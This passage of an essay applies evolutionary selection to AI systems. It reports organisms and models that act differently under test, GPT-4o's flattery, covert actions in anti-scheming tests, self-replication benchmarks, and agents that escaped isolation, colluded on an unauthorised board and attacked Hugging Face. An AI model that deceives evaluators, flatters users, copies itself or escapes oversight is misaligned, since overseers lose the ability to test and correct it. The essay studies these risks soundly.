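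Every agent started with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they produced. The average agent used 309 tokens per answer at the start, so it lost 209 units a round and would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one. Claude wrote the new agent's prompt by rewriting a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors, with no instructions about what to improve.

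After 25 rounds, the average agent used only 160 tokens, and accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%. Accuracy fell even though the market did not reward wrong answers. Agents that worked through a sum step by step used more tokens and got more sums right, so selecting against long answers also made the agents less accurate. Across all the agents in the experiment, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, where the maximum is 1. In a second market, which fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer and charged nothing for tokens, accuracy rose to 94%.

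Pilgrim and colleagues also ran populations in which agents were removed and copied at random. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but with only ten runs this could have been chance. If the rewriting caused the rise, selection in the token market was strong enough to reverse it, meaning that the negative selection term in Price's equation outweighed the positive transmission term.

The change in the experiment was heritable because successful prompts had descendants. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. Nobody told the agents what the market rewarded or that they could go bankrupt, so they could not have been scheming. The main limitation is that the researchers chose two traits they already knew went together. Real customers would also soon abandon an arithmetic service that was wrong nine times out of ten, though side effects they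 cannot easily see would probably last longer.

### Organisms that played dead

Selection can also favour traits that exploit the test itself. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), a collection of researchers' stories compiled by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, includes one from the computer scientist Charles Ofria. He studied digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. In one experiment, he wanted to prevent mutations that made them copy themselves faster.

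Ofria set the system to pause at each mutation and measure the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying speeds stayed level at first but then began to climb. He eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying themselves during the test, and they went back to copying quickly afterwards.

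He then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped, but some organisms began to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying. One that skipped them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could copy itself faster once it was back in the population. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent and deleting any organism that became faster than its ancestors.

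This is clearly heritable deception, and it required no intelligence. Only the organisms that passed the test reproduced, so the test selected for any trait that helped them pass. The case bears on Boudry's claim that deception currently reduces an AI system's fitness, because companies retrain deceptive models and select against the trait in later releases. Companies can do this only when they detect the deception. If a company repeatedly discards the models it catches, it may be left with honest models or with deceptive ones it cannot catch, depending on which arise more often among the variants.

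Ofria's organisms reproduced by themselves over many generations, and selection always favoured faster copying. AI products mostly lack these conditions. Rana and Singh similarly argue that deception by AI agents matters more if deceptive variants can persist, recombine and undergo selection from one deployment to the next. The lineage records they propose would let an auditor do something like Ofria's final check.

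### GPT-4o and user approval

The best-documented case of an unwanted trait in a deployed AI product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users excessively. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

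OpenAI trains such updates by rewarding answers that score well on several measures. This time it had added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the new measure had probably weakened the influence of its main one, which had limited flattery. The company thought other changes, including greater use of memory, might have contributed.

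OpenAI then had to decide whether to replace the old version with the new one. The new version did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for flattery, and the company released the update.

User approval therefore influenced the outcome twice. During training, it changed the weights of a single model, which is closer to teaching than to selection. The later choice between the old and new versions was selection, though with only two candidates and one round. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version within days. Its account does not show flattery building up over generations of models, so the episode is better evidence that approval is a poor measure of quality than that AI systems are evolving to please users.

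GPT-4o's later history more closely fits Hendrycks's prediction that users' attachment to an AI would help it survive. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users who had grown attached to GPT-4o complained, and OpenAI restored it to paying customers within days, but only until February 2026, when it retired the model from ChatGPT.

Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for a stronger drug. Boudry thinks talk of control adds nothing. He sees selecting AI systems for engagement as a familiar commercial harm, like a tobacco company designing cigarettes to be addictive. The comparison fits companies that know what they are selling. But OpenAI seems to have wanted satisfied users, not flattery, and it got both. This is a correlated response, in which selecting for one trait also changes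 another.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use, at least some of the time. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and conversations from 61 sources, a mix of tests and real use, and asked models to identify the tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning there was an 83% chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and a human comparison group scored 0.92.

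The ability to distinguish tests from real use seems to increase with general capability. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues examined the internal activity of 15 models of very different sizes and found that it distinguished tests from real use more clearly in larger models. This is roughly what we would expect if G₁₂ were positive, though comparing models of different sizes does not measure heritable variation among competing variants.

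A model's ability to recognise tests matters if it changes how the model behaves. For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from its users. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement might disappear in real use.

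By 2026, the problem was interfering with safety assessments. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published that February, reports that outside testers at Apollo Research found no clear cases of serious misconduct in preliminary tests. But the model's output so often included remarks that it might be in a test that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, so it gave no formal assessment.

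None of these findings shows that selection caused the trait. Larger models may understand more about their situation, and they learn from text that includes discussions of AI testing. Evidence of selection would have to show that developers kept some versions over others because those versions recognised the tests and behaved better in them, and that later models inherited the difference. A developer could look for this by comparing the versions it rejected with those it released. The necessary conditions for such selection exist at any company that produces several candidate models, releases the one with the best safety scores and builds its next model from that one.

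### What ten thousand clean trials can show

Müller and colleagues object to judging AI systems by their outward behaviour, partly because behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. They give no figures, but a standard calculation shows how large the problem is.

If a system fails at random with probability f each time someone uses it, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. If a developer runs 10,000 trials and sees no failures, it can rule out only failure rates above about 0.03% with 95% confidence, because a system with that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing every trial. A rate of 0.03% would still produce about 300,000 failures in a billion uses. OpenAI told Axios in July 2025 that ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day. To rule out rates above one failure in a billion uses with the same confidence, the developer would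 need about three billion trials without a failure.

The figure of 300,000 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. Most failures would be far from catastrophic. Developers can do better than random trials by searching for inputs that are likely to cause trouble, or by releasing a system to a few users first and watching what happens. But the calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way in trials as in use. A system that fails once in every thousand real uses, but never when it recognises a test, would pass three billion trials without a failure if it recognised them all.

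As Boudry replied, breeders also relied on outward traits until genetic engineering and embryo screening arrived. They could not rule out rare failures either, and some dogs of gentle breeds attack people. Society can tolerate this because each dog can harm only the people near it. Copies of an AI model share the same weights, so an input that causes one to fail may cause millions to fail in the same way.

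Breeding by appearance has also produced unwanted faults. *‘Teleonomes in Tatters’* describes flat-faced dogs that often have trouble giving birth, and commercial turkeys with breasts so broad that they struggle to mate naturally. Better care cannot cure these problems because they are inherited. But they did not threaten human control, since a turkey that cannot mate without help depends on the farmer more than its ancestors did. The history of breeding therefore supports Boudry on control, but it gives no reason to expect that selection on outward traits will avoid hidden defects.

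Unlike traditional breeders, AI developers can examine and alter a system's internal workings directly. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported that it had found patterns of internal activity associated with recognising a test. When its researchers suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Testing outward behaviour alone would not have revealed this. But the method depends on knowing which patterns to look for, and any that the researchers failed to identify would have stayed active during the experiment.

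## AI systems that copy themselves without permission

A company that discovers a fault in its model can withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. It would lose that power if AI systems copied themselves and ran the copies on computers the company could not reach. Müller and colleagues call this the ecosystem scenario. AI systems would compete for computing power and money, and those that left the most copies would become more common whether or not anyone wanted them. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and agree that it could be a grave danger, but they disagree with Müller and colleagues about how near it is.

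### What a feral population would need

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica must include the model's weights, the code around them and the software that runs both. But one act of copying does not start evolution, which requires a population.

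To keep running, the copies need computers and electricity, which somebody normally pays for. Suppose each copy makes a new one every ten days on average, but the owners of the computers find and delete copies after an average of five days. Each copy then makes an average of half a new copy, and after ten generations a population of 1,000 shrinks to about one. If copies lasted an average of 20 days instead, each would make two new copies on average, and after ten generations 1,000 copies would become about a million.

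The copies also have to meet Lewontin's conditions, for example by rewriting their own instructions and passing the new version on. And the copying has to continue for many generations before people regain control.

According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues accept that AI systems do not yet meet all these requirements. Humans still maintain the systems, and the rules under which companies deploy them still limit open-ended evolution.

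A feral population would also start with the traits that people had bred into it. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. Escaped AI systems might likewise stay helpful in most respects for many generations, but a habit of asking permission before copying would not last, because systems with that habit would leave no unauthorised copies.

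### Measured progress towards self-copying

The most systematic measurements come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. Its test suite, *RepliBench*, has 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, copying the weights onto new computers, and staying on those computers for long periods.

When AISI published its first results in April 2025, the best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of nine. The score was generous because it was the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A model that succeeds in only 7% of independent attempts would score 52%.

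AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* instead gives average success rates on 11 of the 20 families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still judged models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access. Those later stages matter most for the ecosystem scenario, because a population that keeps losing its computers dies out.

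Success rates on separate tasks also overstate the chance of completing the whole sequence. If a system had a 60% chance at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four only 13% of the time, and in reality it would also have to avoid detection. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try to. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying there was "not yet evidence" of models spontaneously attempting to replicate themselves.

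Those figures are now more than a year old, and newer models are more capable. In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported an experiment in which an AI agent copied itself to another computer and the copy then did the same. A month earlier, Müller and colleagues had written that no known agent was capable of full self-replication. The experiment does not show whether such copies could keep running for months while the computers' owners tried to remove them. Natural selection also could not act on a chain of exact copies, because it requires differences between them.

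### The dispute over how near it is

Müller and colleagues published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. Boudry thought they had overstated how close the danger was. He replied first in Quillette, with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and then in a PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*.

They had described some current techniques as edging closer to the ecosystem scenario, and their most striking example was the Darwin Gödel Machine. Boudry objected that people still decided which of its agents reproduced. He also rejected their suggestion that AI might be approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Natural selection had shaped the COVID-19 virus's lineage in bats and other animals over an immense time, he argued, whereas humans have controlled AI systems for their whole history.

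Müller and colleagues replied that Boudry had misread the comparison. They agreed that the virus had evolved in the wild and that AI systems might be only at the first steps. But they argued that scientists had known the routes by which animal diseases reach humans, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubted that anyone could have mapped every route in advance, since many epidemiologists had considered influenza the most likely source of the next pandemic. He expects it to be just as hard to predict which feral AI systems would cause trouble.

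Neither side claims that an AI lineage has already evolved in the wild, but they disagree about how reassuring that is. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They add that they and Hendrycks share the intuition that regulation is needed immediately.

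Boudry answers that the principle tends to leave out the harm that caution can do. In his view, excessive fear of nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. He allows that a narrower rule, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "anti-catastrophe principle", may apply to irreversible harms.

The converging intuitions are weak evidence, because Müller and colleagues built on Hendrycks's paper. But Boudry's objection to the precautionary principle has little force against a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which is the most relevant measure here. He supports such a ban himself, and society would give up few benefits under it.

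### The Hugging Face incident

The question became less hypothetical in July 2026, when agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published its findings that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

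One reader of Boudry's essay described what the agents did as "functional self-preservation and replication strategies". Lewontin's conditions for natural selection are one way to check that description. The agents probably varied, if only because each had read and done different things. But natural selection would also require some agents to last longer or start more new agents because of how they behaved, and the new agents to inherit that behaviour. Passing messages and files between existing agents is horizontal transmission, which can change a group's behaviour without any reproduction. METR also judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, which is a different aim from spreading.

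The techniques the agents shared are a better candidate for selection than the agents themselves. If one agent posted a way around an obstacle, and others copied it, altered it and dropped the versions that failed, the surviving versions would have a line of descent, like practices that firms copy from one another. An investigator could look for this by tracing individual techniques through posts on the board and checking whether the useful ones spread further and kept their later improvements.

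The number of agents that joined the attack does not show how the behaviour became common, because agents can copy a behaviour from each other, or similar agents with the same task can reach the same idea separately. The attack lasted only from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The incident is strong evidence that agents can escape a test environment and work together, but much weaker evidence of evolution, because nothing in these findings shows a trait passing from one generation of agents to the next.

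### Worms and digital parasites

Computer viruses and worms have been copying themselves without permission since the 1980s. A comment under one of Boudry's essays calls them a "decades-long natural experiment in self-propagating software". They have not caused civilisation to collapse, even though the network they spread on now connects billions of machines.

Worms spread from computer to computer without anyone opening a file. David Moore and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the number of computers infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Slammer went through many generations on many computers, but it could not evolve because every copy was the same.

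Some malicious programs, called polymorphic viruses, change the appearance of their code with each copy so that antivirus software will not recognise them. But a programmer wrote the routine that makes these changes, and it does not affect what the virus does. Changes in behaviour have mostly come from programmers releasing new versions, because a random change to ordinary code usually breaks it.

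The ecologist Tom Ray removed that obstacle in Tierra, a simulated computer he built around 1990. He filled its memory with short programs that copied themselves and competed for space and processing time, and he designed their language so that mutated programs often still worked. Nobody scored the programs, and Ray thought that if they were free to evolve, they would discover "means of mutual exploitation" that nobody would have thought of.

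His first program had 80 instructions. A parasite with only 45 soon appeared. It had lost the instructions for copying and used those of a neighbouring program instead. Because it was shorter, it took less time to copy. Some hosts then evolved resistance. Hyperparasites, which exploited the parasites, appeared later, as did cooperating programs that cheats soon invaded, as The Brighter Side of News recounts. In Avida, a later, similar system, conflict between hosts and parasites repeatedly drove the evolution of more complex functions.

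Parasites similarly appear readily among self-copying molecules, both in models and in laboratory experiments. They can destroy the whole population unless walls or distance keep some of the molecules apart. A selfish copier may therefore harm other copiers first.

Tierra shows that exploitation can evolve without intelligence or intent. It is much weaker evidence about how capable evolved programs would become. Its programs stayed tiny, and researchers have found it hard to build any digital world that keeps producing new kinds of complexity.

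Whether computer worms or bacteria are the better precedent for AI agents depends on how the agents would come to vary. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), Müller and colleagues suggest that a language model could predict what it needs to survive, then find code for it and add that code to itself. Bacteria do something comparable when they acquire resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. An agent that could do this would not depend on lucky mutations, so the tame history of computer worms would be a poor guide to how it would evolve.

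On the other hand, a computer's owner is more likely to notice an unwanted copy of an AI agent than a copy of the Slammer worm. Slammer was only 376 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph, while a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes and needs expensive chips to run at a useful speed.

### Why generation time matters

Suppose a variant leaves 10% more copies per generation than the rest of the population. The ratio of the variant to everything else then grows by a factor of 1.1 each time. To go from 1% of the population to 99%, that ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99, which is a factor of 9,801. The number of generations is

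ln(9,801)/ln(1.1) ≈ 96

At three generations a year, which might be the pace of a company's product releases, this takes 32 years. At one a day, it takes about three months. A regulator would have time to study the process for a decade at the slower pace, but might not notice it at the faster pace until it was nearly over.

The calculation starts at 1% because a new variant in a single copy can easily disappear by chance. If each copy of the variant leaves a random number of successors, averaging 1.1, while the rest of the population holds steady, the variant has only about an 18% chance of becoming established. The calculation also covers only one trait. Even at one generation a day, fifty improvements spreading one after another would take about 13 years, unless the agents could combine improvements from different lineages or design several at once.

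Attempts to remove AI copies can give some variants an advantage much larger than 10%. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research compares imperfect control of AI reproduction to antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a clean-up operation deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only 90% of a variant that hides better. Copies of the variant are then ten times as likely to survive as ordinary copies, and four such operations would raise the variant's share of the population from 1% to about 99%.

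Those four operations would also leave only one in ten thousand of the variant's copies, unless the survivors multiplied in between. Imperfect removal can therefore still work against a small population. It becomes dangerous when the population is large or recovers quickly, because some copies then always survive, and those are the ones best at hiding.

Boudry accepts that feral AI systems would be very hard to eradicate. He expects an arms race like the one between malware and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. Defenders can design a countermeasure and send it to millions of computers without waiting for generations to pass. His forecast depends on defenders keeping up, and he thinks they would fail only if a rogue system improved itself too fast for anyone to respond.

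### Personas that users pass on

People can spread a piece of text from one chatbot to another without copying a whole AI system. Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, described similar chatbot personas that she traced mainly to conversations with GPT-4o from the spring of 2025. The personas spoke of spirals, recursion and awakening, and some users came to see them as conscious partners. Users posted prompts meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots. Some also published texts that they hoped would enter the training data of later models.

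These prompts can meet Lewontin's conditions even though no model's weights change. Users and chatbots rewrite the text, people repost some versions more than others, and a reposted prompt resembles the one it came from. Selection would favour whatever makes people repost a prompt, which could include flattery or a sense of mission, whether or not these benefit the user.

Lopez's evidence consists of cases she found by searching online posts, especially on Reddit. It cannot show how common the personas were, and it over-represents people who like to publicise them. She did not measure whether some versions of a prompt spread faster than others.

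A simpler explanation for much of the resemblance is that everyone talking to GPT-4o was using the same model, so similar conversations could have produced similar personas without any copying between users. Researchers could test this by comparing personas that began with another user's prompt with personas that arose without one. If both kinds shared equally distinctive phrases, inheritance would explain little of the resemblance.

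### When a copier can afford to do harm

A parasite that kills its host too quickly may die before it can spread. Boudry finds this somewhat reassuring, and writes that parasites almost never wipe out their host populations and that viruses often become less lethal over time.

Epidemiologists treat this as a trade-off. Roy Anderson and Robert May (1982) analysed it in *Coevolution of Hosts and Parasites*. In a simple version, the average number of new infections that one infected host causes in a susceptible population is

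R₀ = β/(μ + α + γ)

Here β is the rate at which an infected host infects others. Infections end at the rate μ + α + γ, where μ is the host's ordinary death rate, α is the extra death rate due to the infection, and γ is the recovery rate. A strain that multiplies faster inside its host tends to raise β, but it also raises α, which shortens the infection.

Suppose a mild strain infects 0.1 new hosts a day for ten days, causing 1.0 new infections. A moderate strain infects 0.3 a day for eight days, causing 2.4, and a severe one infects 0.5 a day for three days, causing 1.5. Selection favours the moderate strain, which does more harm than the mild one.

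Something like this happened after Australian authorities released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, the most common strains were less lethal but still killed roughly 70 to 95%. These strains spread more because infected rabbits lived longer, which gave mosquitoes more time to carry the virus to other rabbits.

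The trade-off protects only the hosts a parasite needs. *Amphibian Fungal Panzootic Causes Catastrophic and Ongoing Loss of Biodiversity* (Scheele et al., 2019) linked chytrid fungi to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, 90 of them presumed extinct. These fungi can wipe out a vulnerable species partly because they survive in others that tolerate them. Boudry himself mentions that early humans drove several large animals to extinction. Those humans also had other things to eat. He thinks feral AI systems would be in a weaker position than those hunters because they would have to compete with obedient AI systems working for people.

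The immediate host of a self-copying AI system is a computer. A copy that crashes its host or runs up an enormous bill will probably not keep running there, so selection may favour copies that use little processing time and go unnoticed. This protects people less than it protects the computer, because a copy could steal from strangers or help criminals without damaging its host. The computer would also be less protected if several kinds of copy shared it, since a copy that used less processing time would leave more for its rivals.

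Harm can also be a by-product of growth. In an example from Müller and colleagues, reported by The Brighter Side of News, cyanobacteria released oxygen, which made much of the Earth hostile to earlier organisms that could not tolerate it. The cyanobacteria did not need those organisms, so the trade-off did not limit the harm they did. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says that an efficiently self-replicating AI system will "sooner or later" divert resources vital to human survival. That assumes the system would keep growing until it competed with people on a large scale, which no computer worm has come close to doing.

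At present, copies would depend on people to make chips and keep power stations running. This gives a system that can plan ahead a reason not to destroy human society. Natural selection would favour such restraint only weakly, because a copy that damaged the electricity supply would hurt its rivals as much as itself. If machines could one day do all this work, copies would no longer need people for it.

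## Competition that leaves firms and states little choice

People could lose control of AI systems even if no system ever escaped, because companies and governments compete with each other. If one of them refuses a harmful but profitable practice, a less scrupulous rival may take its customers or territory and then decide which AI systems to copy. Boudry and Friederich compare AI systems to dogs, and assume that companies and governments, like dog breeders, can choose obedient and harmless ones. But competition would also select among the companies and governments themselves, so their good intentions might not protect anyone for long.

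### Alexander's traps

The best-known version of this argument is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch is an ancient god to whom parents were said to sacrifice their children. Alexander took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for situations that everyone dislikes but nobody can end alone.

One of his fourteen examples is a lake with 1,000 competing fish farms. In clean water, each farm would earn $1,000 a month. But the waste from each farm lowers every farm's earnings by $1, so none earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches his filter off earns $999, while the others earn $699. The other farmers have the same reason to switch theirs off, and if they all do, their earnings fall back to zero.

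So far, this example involves only incentives, because the farmers change their behaviour and nobody replaces them. Selection also operates if farms use their profits to expand. The farmer without a filter has $300 more each month to spend on new ponds, so the other farmers' share of the business shrinks even if they all keep their filters running.

Alexander's clearest case of selection is an imaginary island of rats. The first rats have plenty of food and spend their days making art. They multiply until food runs short. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food. Fewer of its members die in each generation than other rats, until no rat makes art any more. In cases like this, competition favors those willing to give up anything that does not help them compete. Alexander fears that humans or their successors could lose art, love and eventually consciousness this way.

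Alexander lists four things that have held the process back. Resources are sometimes plentiful, physical limits make some kinds of cruelty unprofitable, companies and politicians have to please customers and voters, and people can coordinate through laws and customs. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia, for example, would lose customers if its quality fell too far and workers if its wages did. But it might use a pesticide that harms customers without their knowledge, and it would no longer need the workers if someone invented a robot that picked coffee more cheaply. Alexander expects technology to weaken all four restraints. He proposes putting a single superintelligence with human values in charge.

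He also describes a case in which poor heredity hinders natural selection. The Quiverfull movement encourages Christians to have as many children as possible. Its supporters calculated that if they started as 2% of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, they would make up half the population within three generations. But they also reported that 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. If that were true of their own children, each couple would have only 1.6 children who stayed, too few to replace the parents.

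### What restraint costs

In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the world is in much better shape than Alexander's examples suggest. Bad statistics are common in science, but scientists have exposed many results that do not replicate and have raised their standards. Governments hand money to favoured companies, but few governments seize most of their country's wealth.

His explanation is that real competition is imperfect. Under perfect competition, many firms sell identical goods to well-informed buyers, and newcomers can enter freely. A firm that spends anything on goals other than profit then has higher costs than its rivals and fails. Real firms have loyal customers, patents or good locations, so they can often afford to treat their workers well or clean up their waste.

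How long restrained firms last depends on how much restraint slows their growth. Suppose careful firms make up 90% of an industry and grow by 3% a year, while ruthless ones grow by 5%. The ruthless firms would need about 230 years to make up 90% of the industry. If the careful firms grew by 5% and the ruthless ones by 30%, it would take only about 21 years. The wide productivity gaps between factories suggest that markets often remove weaker competitors slowly. But in a new industry where a few months' lead brings in most of the customers, weaker competitors could disappear much faster.

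Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, another reply, argues that kindness can win if people are 95% selfish rather than completely selfish. That much kindness is not enough in the fish-farm example, where a farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and costs the other 999 farmers $999 in total. If he gives their losses 5% of the weight he gives his own, they count for about $50, so he still switches it off. He would have to give them a weight of about 30% to leave it on.

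Farmers who care a little about others could do more good by policing each other. If each paid $1 a month, they could hire an inspector to fine anyone without a filter, and a $400 fine would make cheating unprofitable. Without such an arrangement, selection still works against the kind farmers, because they earn less and expand more slowly.

### The production web

Alexander's examples are mostly about people. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how competition between companies that use AI could kill everyone, even if no single person, company or AI system was mainly responsible. "Multipolar" means there are several powerful parties instead of one.

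In Critch's main story, software companies sell an AI tool that helps managers make more profitable decisions. It soon does most of the managers' work, and companies that do not use it fall behind. Mostly automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade with each other, until they need nothing from the rest of the economy. Critch calls this network the production web. People receive cheap goods and generous retirement packages, so it is hard to prove in court that anyone was harmed. Governments struggle to keep track of what the companies are doing. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive.

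Critch then varies the story so that, in one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, which had stopped using banks in the original story. Countries with loose rules then attract the companies and prosper, while stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Both versions end the same way. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going, and the straggler hurries to catch up. Similarly, shutting down or reforming one AI company might not change the outcome, because a competitor would take over its role.

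In Critch's story, competition selects for fast production. People first lose control of the economy and then lose the resources they need to live. Critch therefore recommends reducing competitive pressure and finding ways for companies to cooperate, as well as making each AI system safe.

Some readers objected that the AI systems Critch described must already be disobeying their owners, because an AI chief executive that served its shareholders would not let them run out of oxygen. Critch replied that boards would tell their AI executives to consult them less often, because consultation slows a company down. The executives would follow this instruction faithfully but make more decisions that the boards disliked. He warned against treating almost perfect obedience as perfect, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This calculation assumes that errors compound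 and nobody corrects them.

Critch and his readers also disagreed about the cost of looking after people. One reader thought it would be tiny compared with what an automated economy could produce. If looking after people lowered a company's annual growth from 5% to 4.9%, companies that ignored people would need about 4,600 years to grow from 10% of the economy to 90%. Critch agreed that the cost would be tiny in the long run, but expected ruthless companies to have a larger advantage early on, when the new industries were taking shape. Neither side had measurements of that advantage.

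### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument to governments and culture. It says that economies and states serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them through votes, strikes and boycotts, and partly because these systems have always needed people. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of economic output and household spending about 70% of demand. Companies therefore have to attract workers and sell things that people want, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Ideas also need people to repeat them, so a belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them.

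If AI could do all this work more cheaply, companies and governments would need people less, and competition would push them to replace people with AI. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would be slower than its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues expect people who resist this pressure to lose their positions to people who do not. The process would select for companies, governments and ideas that need fewer humans.

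People would lose influence first. They might still be rich, but most economic activity would serve purposes they had not chosen. In a worse outcome, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they could not afford necessities. Changes in one area would also make changes in the others harder to resist. Companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could use their money to influence laws and public opinion, and a government that relied on taxes from those companies would have less reason to listen to voters.

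Oil-dependent states give some idea of what might happen. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that depend on oil exports tend to be less democratic, and suggested that this is partly because their governments do not need to tax their citizens. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a long period and found no such general effect. Norway was a democracy long before it became rich from oil, and it has remained one. Dependence on taxpayers may therefore matter more for creating democratic institutions than for keeping them.

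Kulveit and colleagues' cultural example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. Some models from other companies now produce the same character after a few lines of prompting. This could be an early case of a cultural trait that spreads because machines reproduce it easily. But developers noticed it and now usually adjust their products to prevent it, so people have so far succeeded in selecting against this unwanted trait.

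*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques this gradual scenario and one other, points out that such accounts assume AI progress will be uninterrupted and people will not use their remaining power to protect themselves. Kulveit and colleagues accept that share ownership, redistribution or a basic income could keep people prosperous for a time. But a country that spent heavily on its citizens would have to keep up with countries that spent the money on more AI. How hard that would be depends partly on whether the decline in conquest since 1945 lasts.

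### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winning team's AI works safely with probability equal to that team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

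Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins safely if e is 0, but considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the other team's outcome is worth s(1 − e) on average. The other team could instead win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which would be worth almost s − Δ. Cutting safety therefore pays if

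s − Δ > s(1 − e), or es > Δ

The leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e), capped at 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

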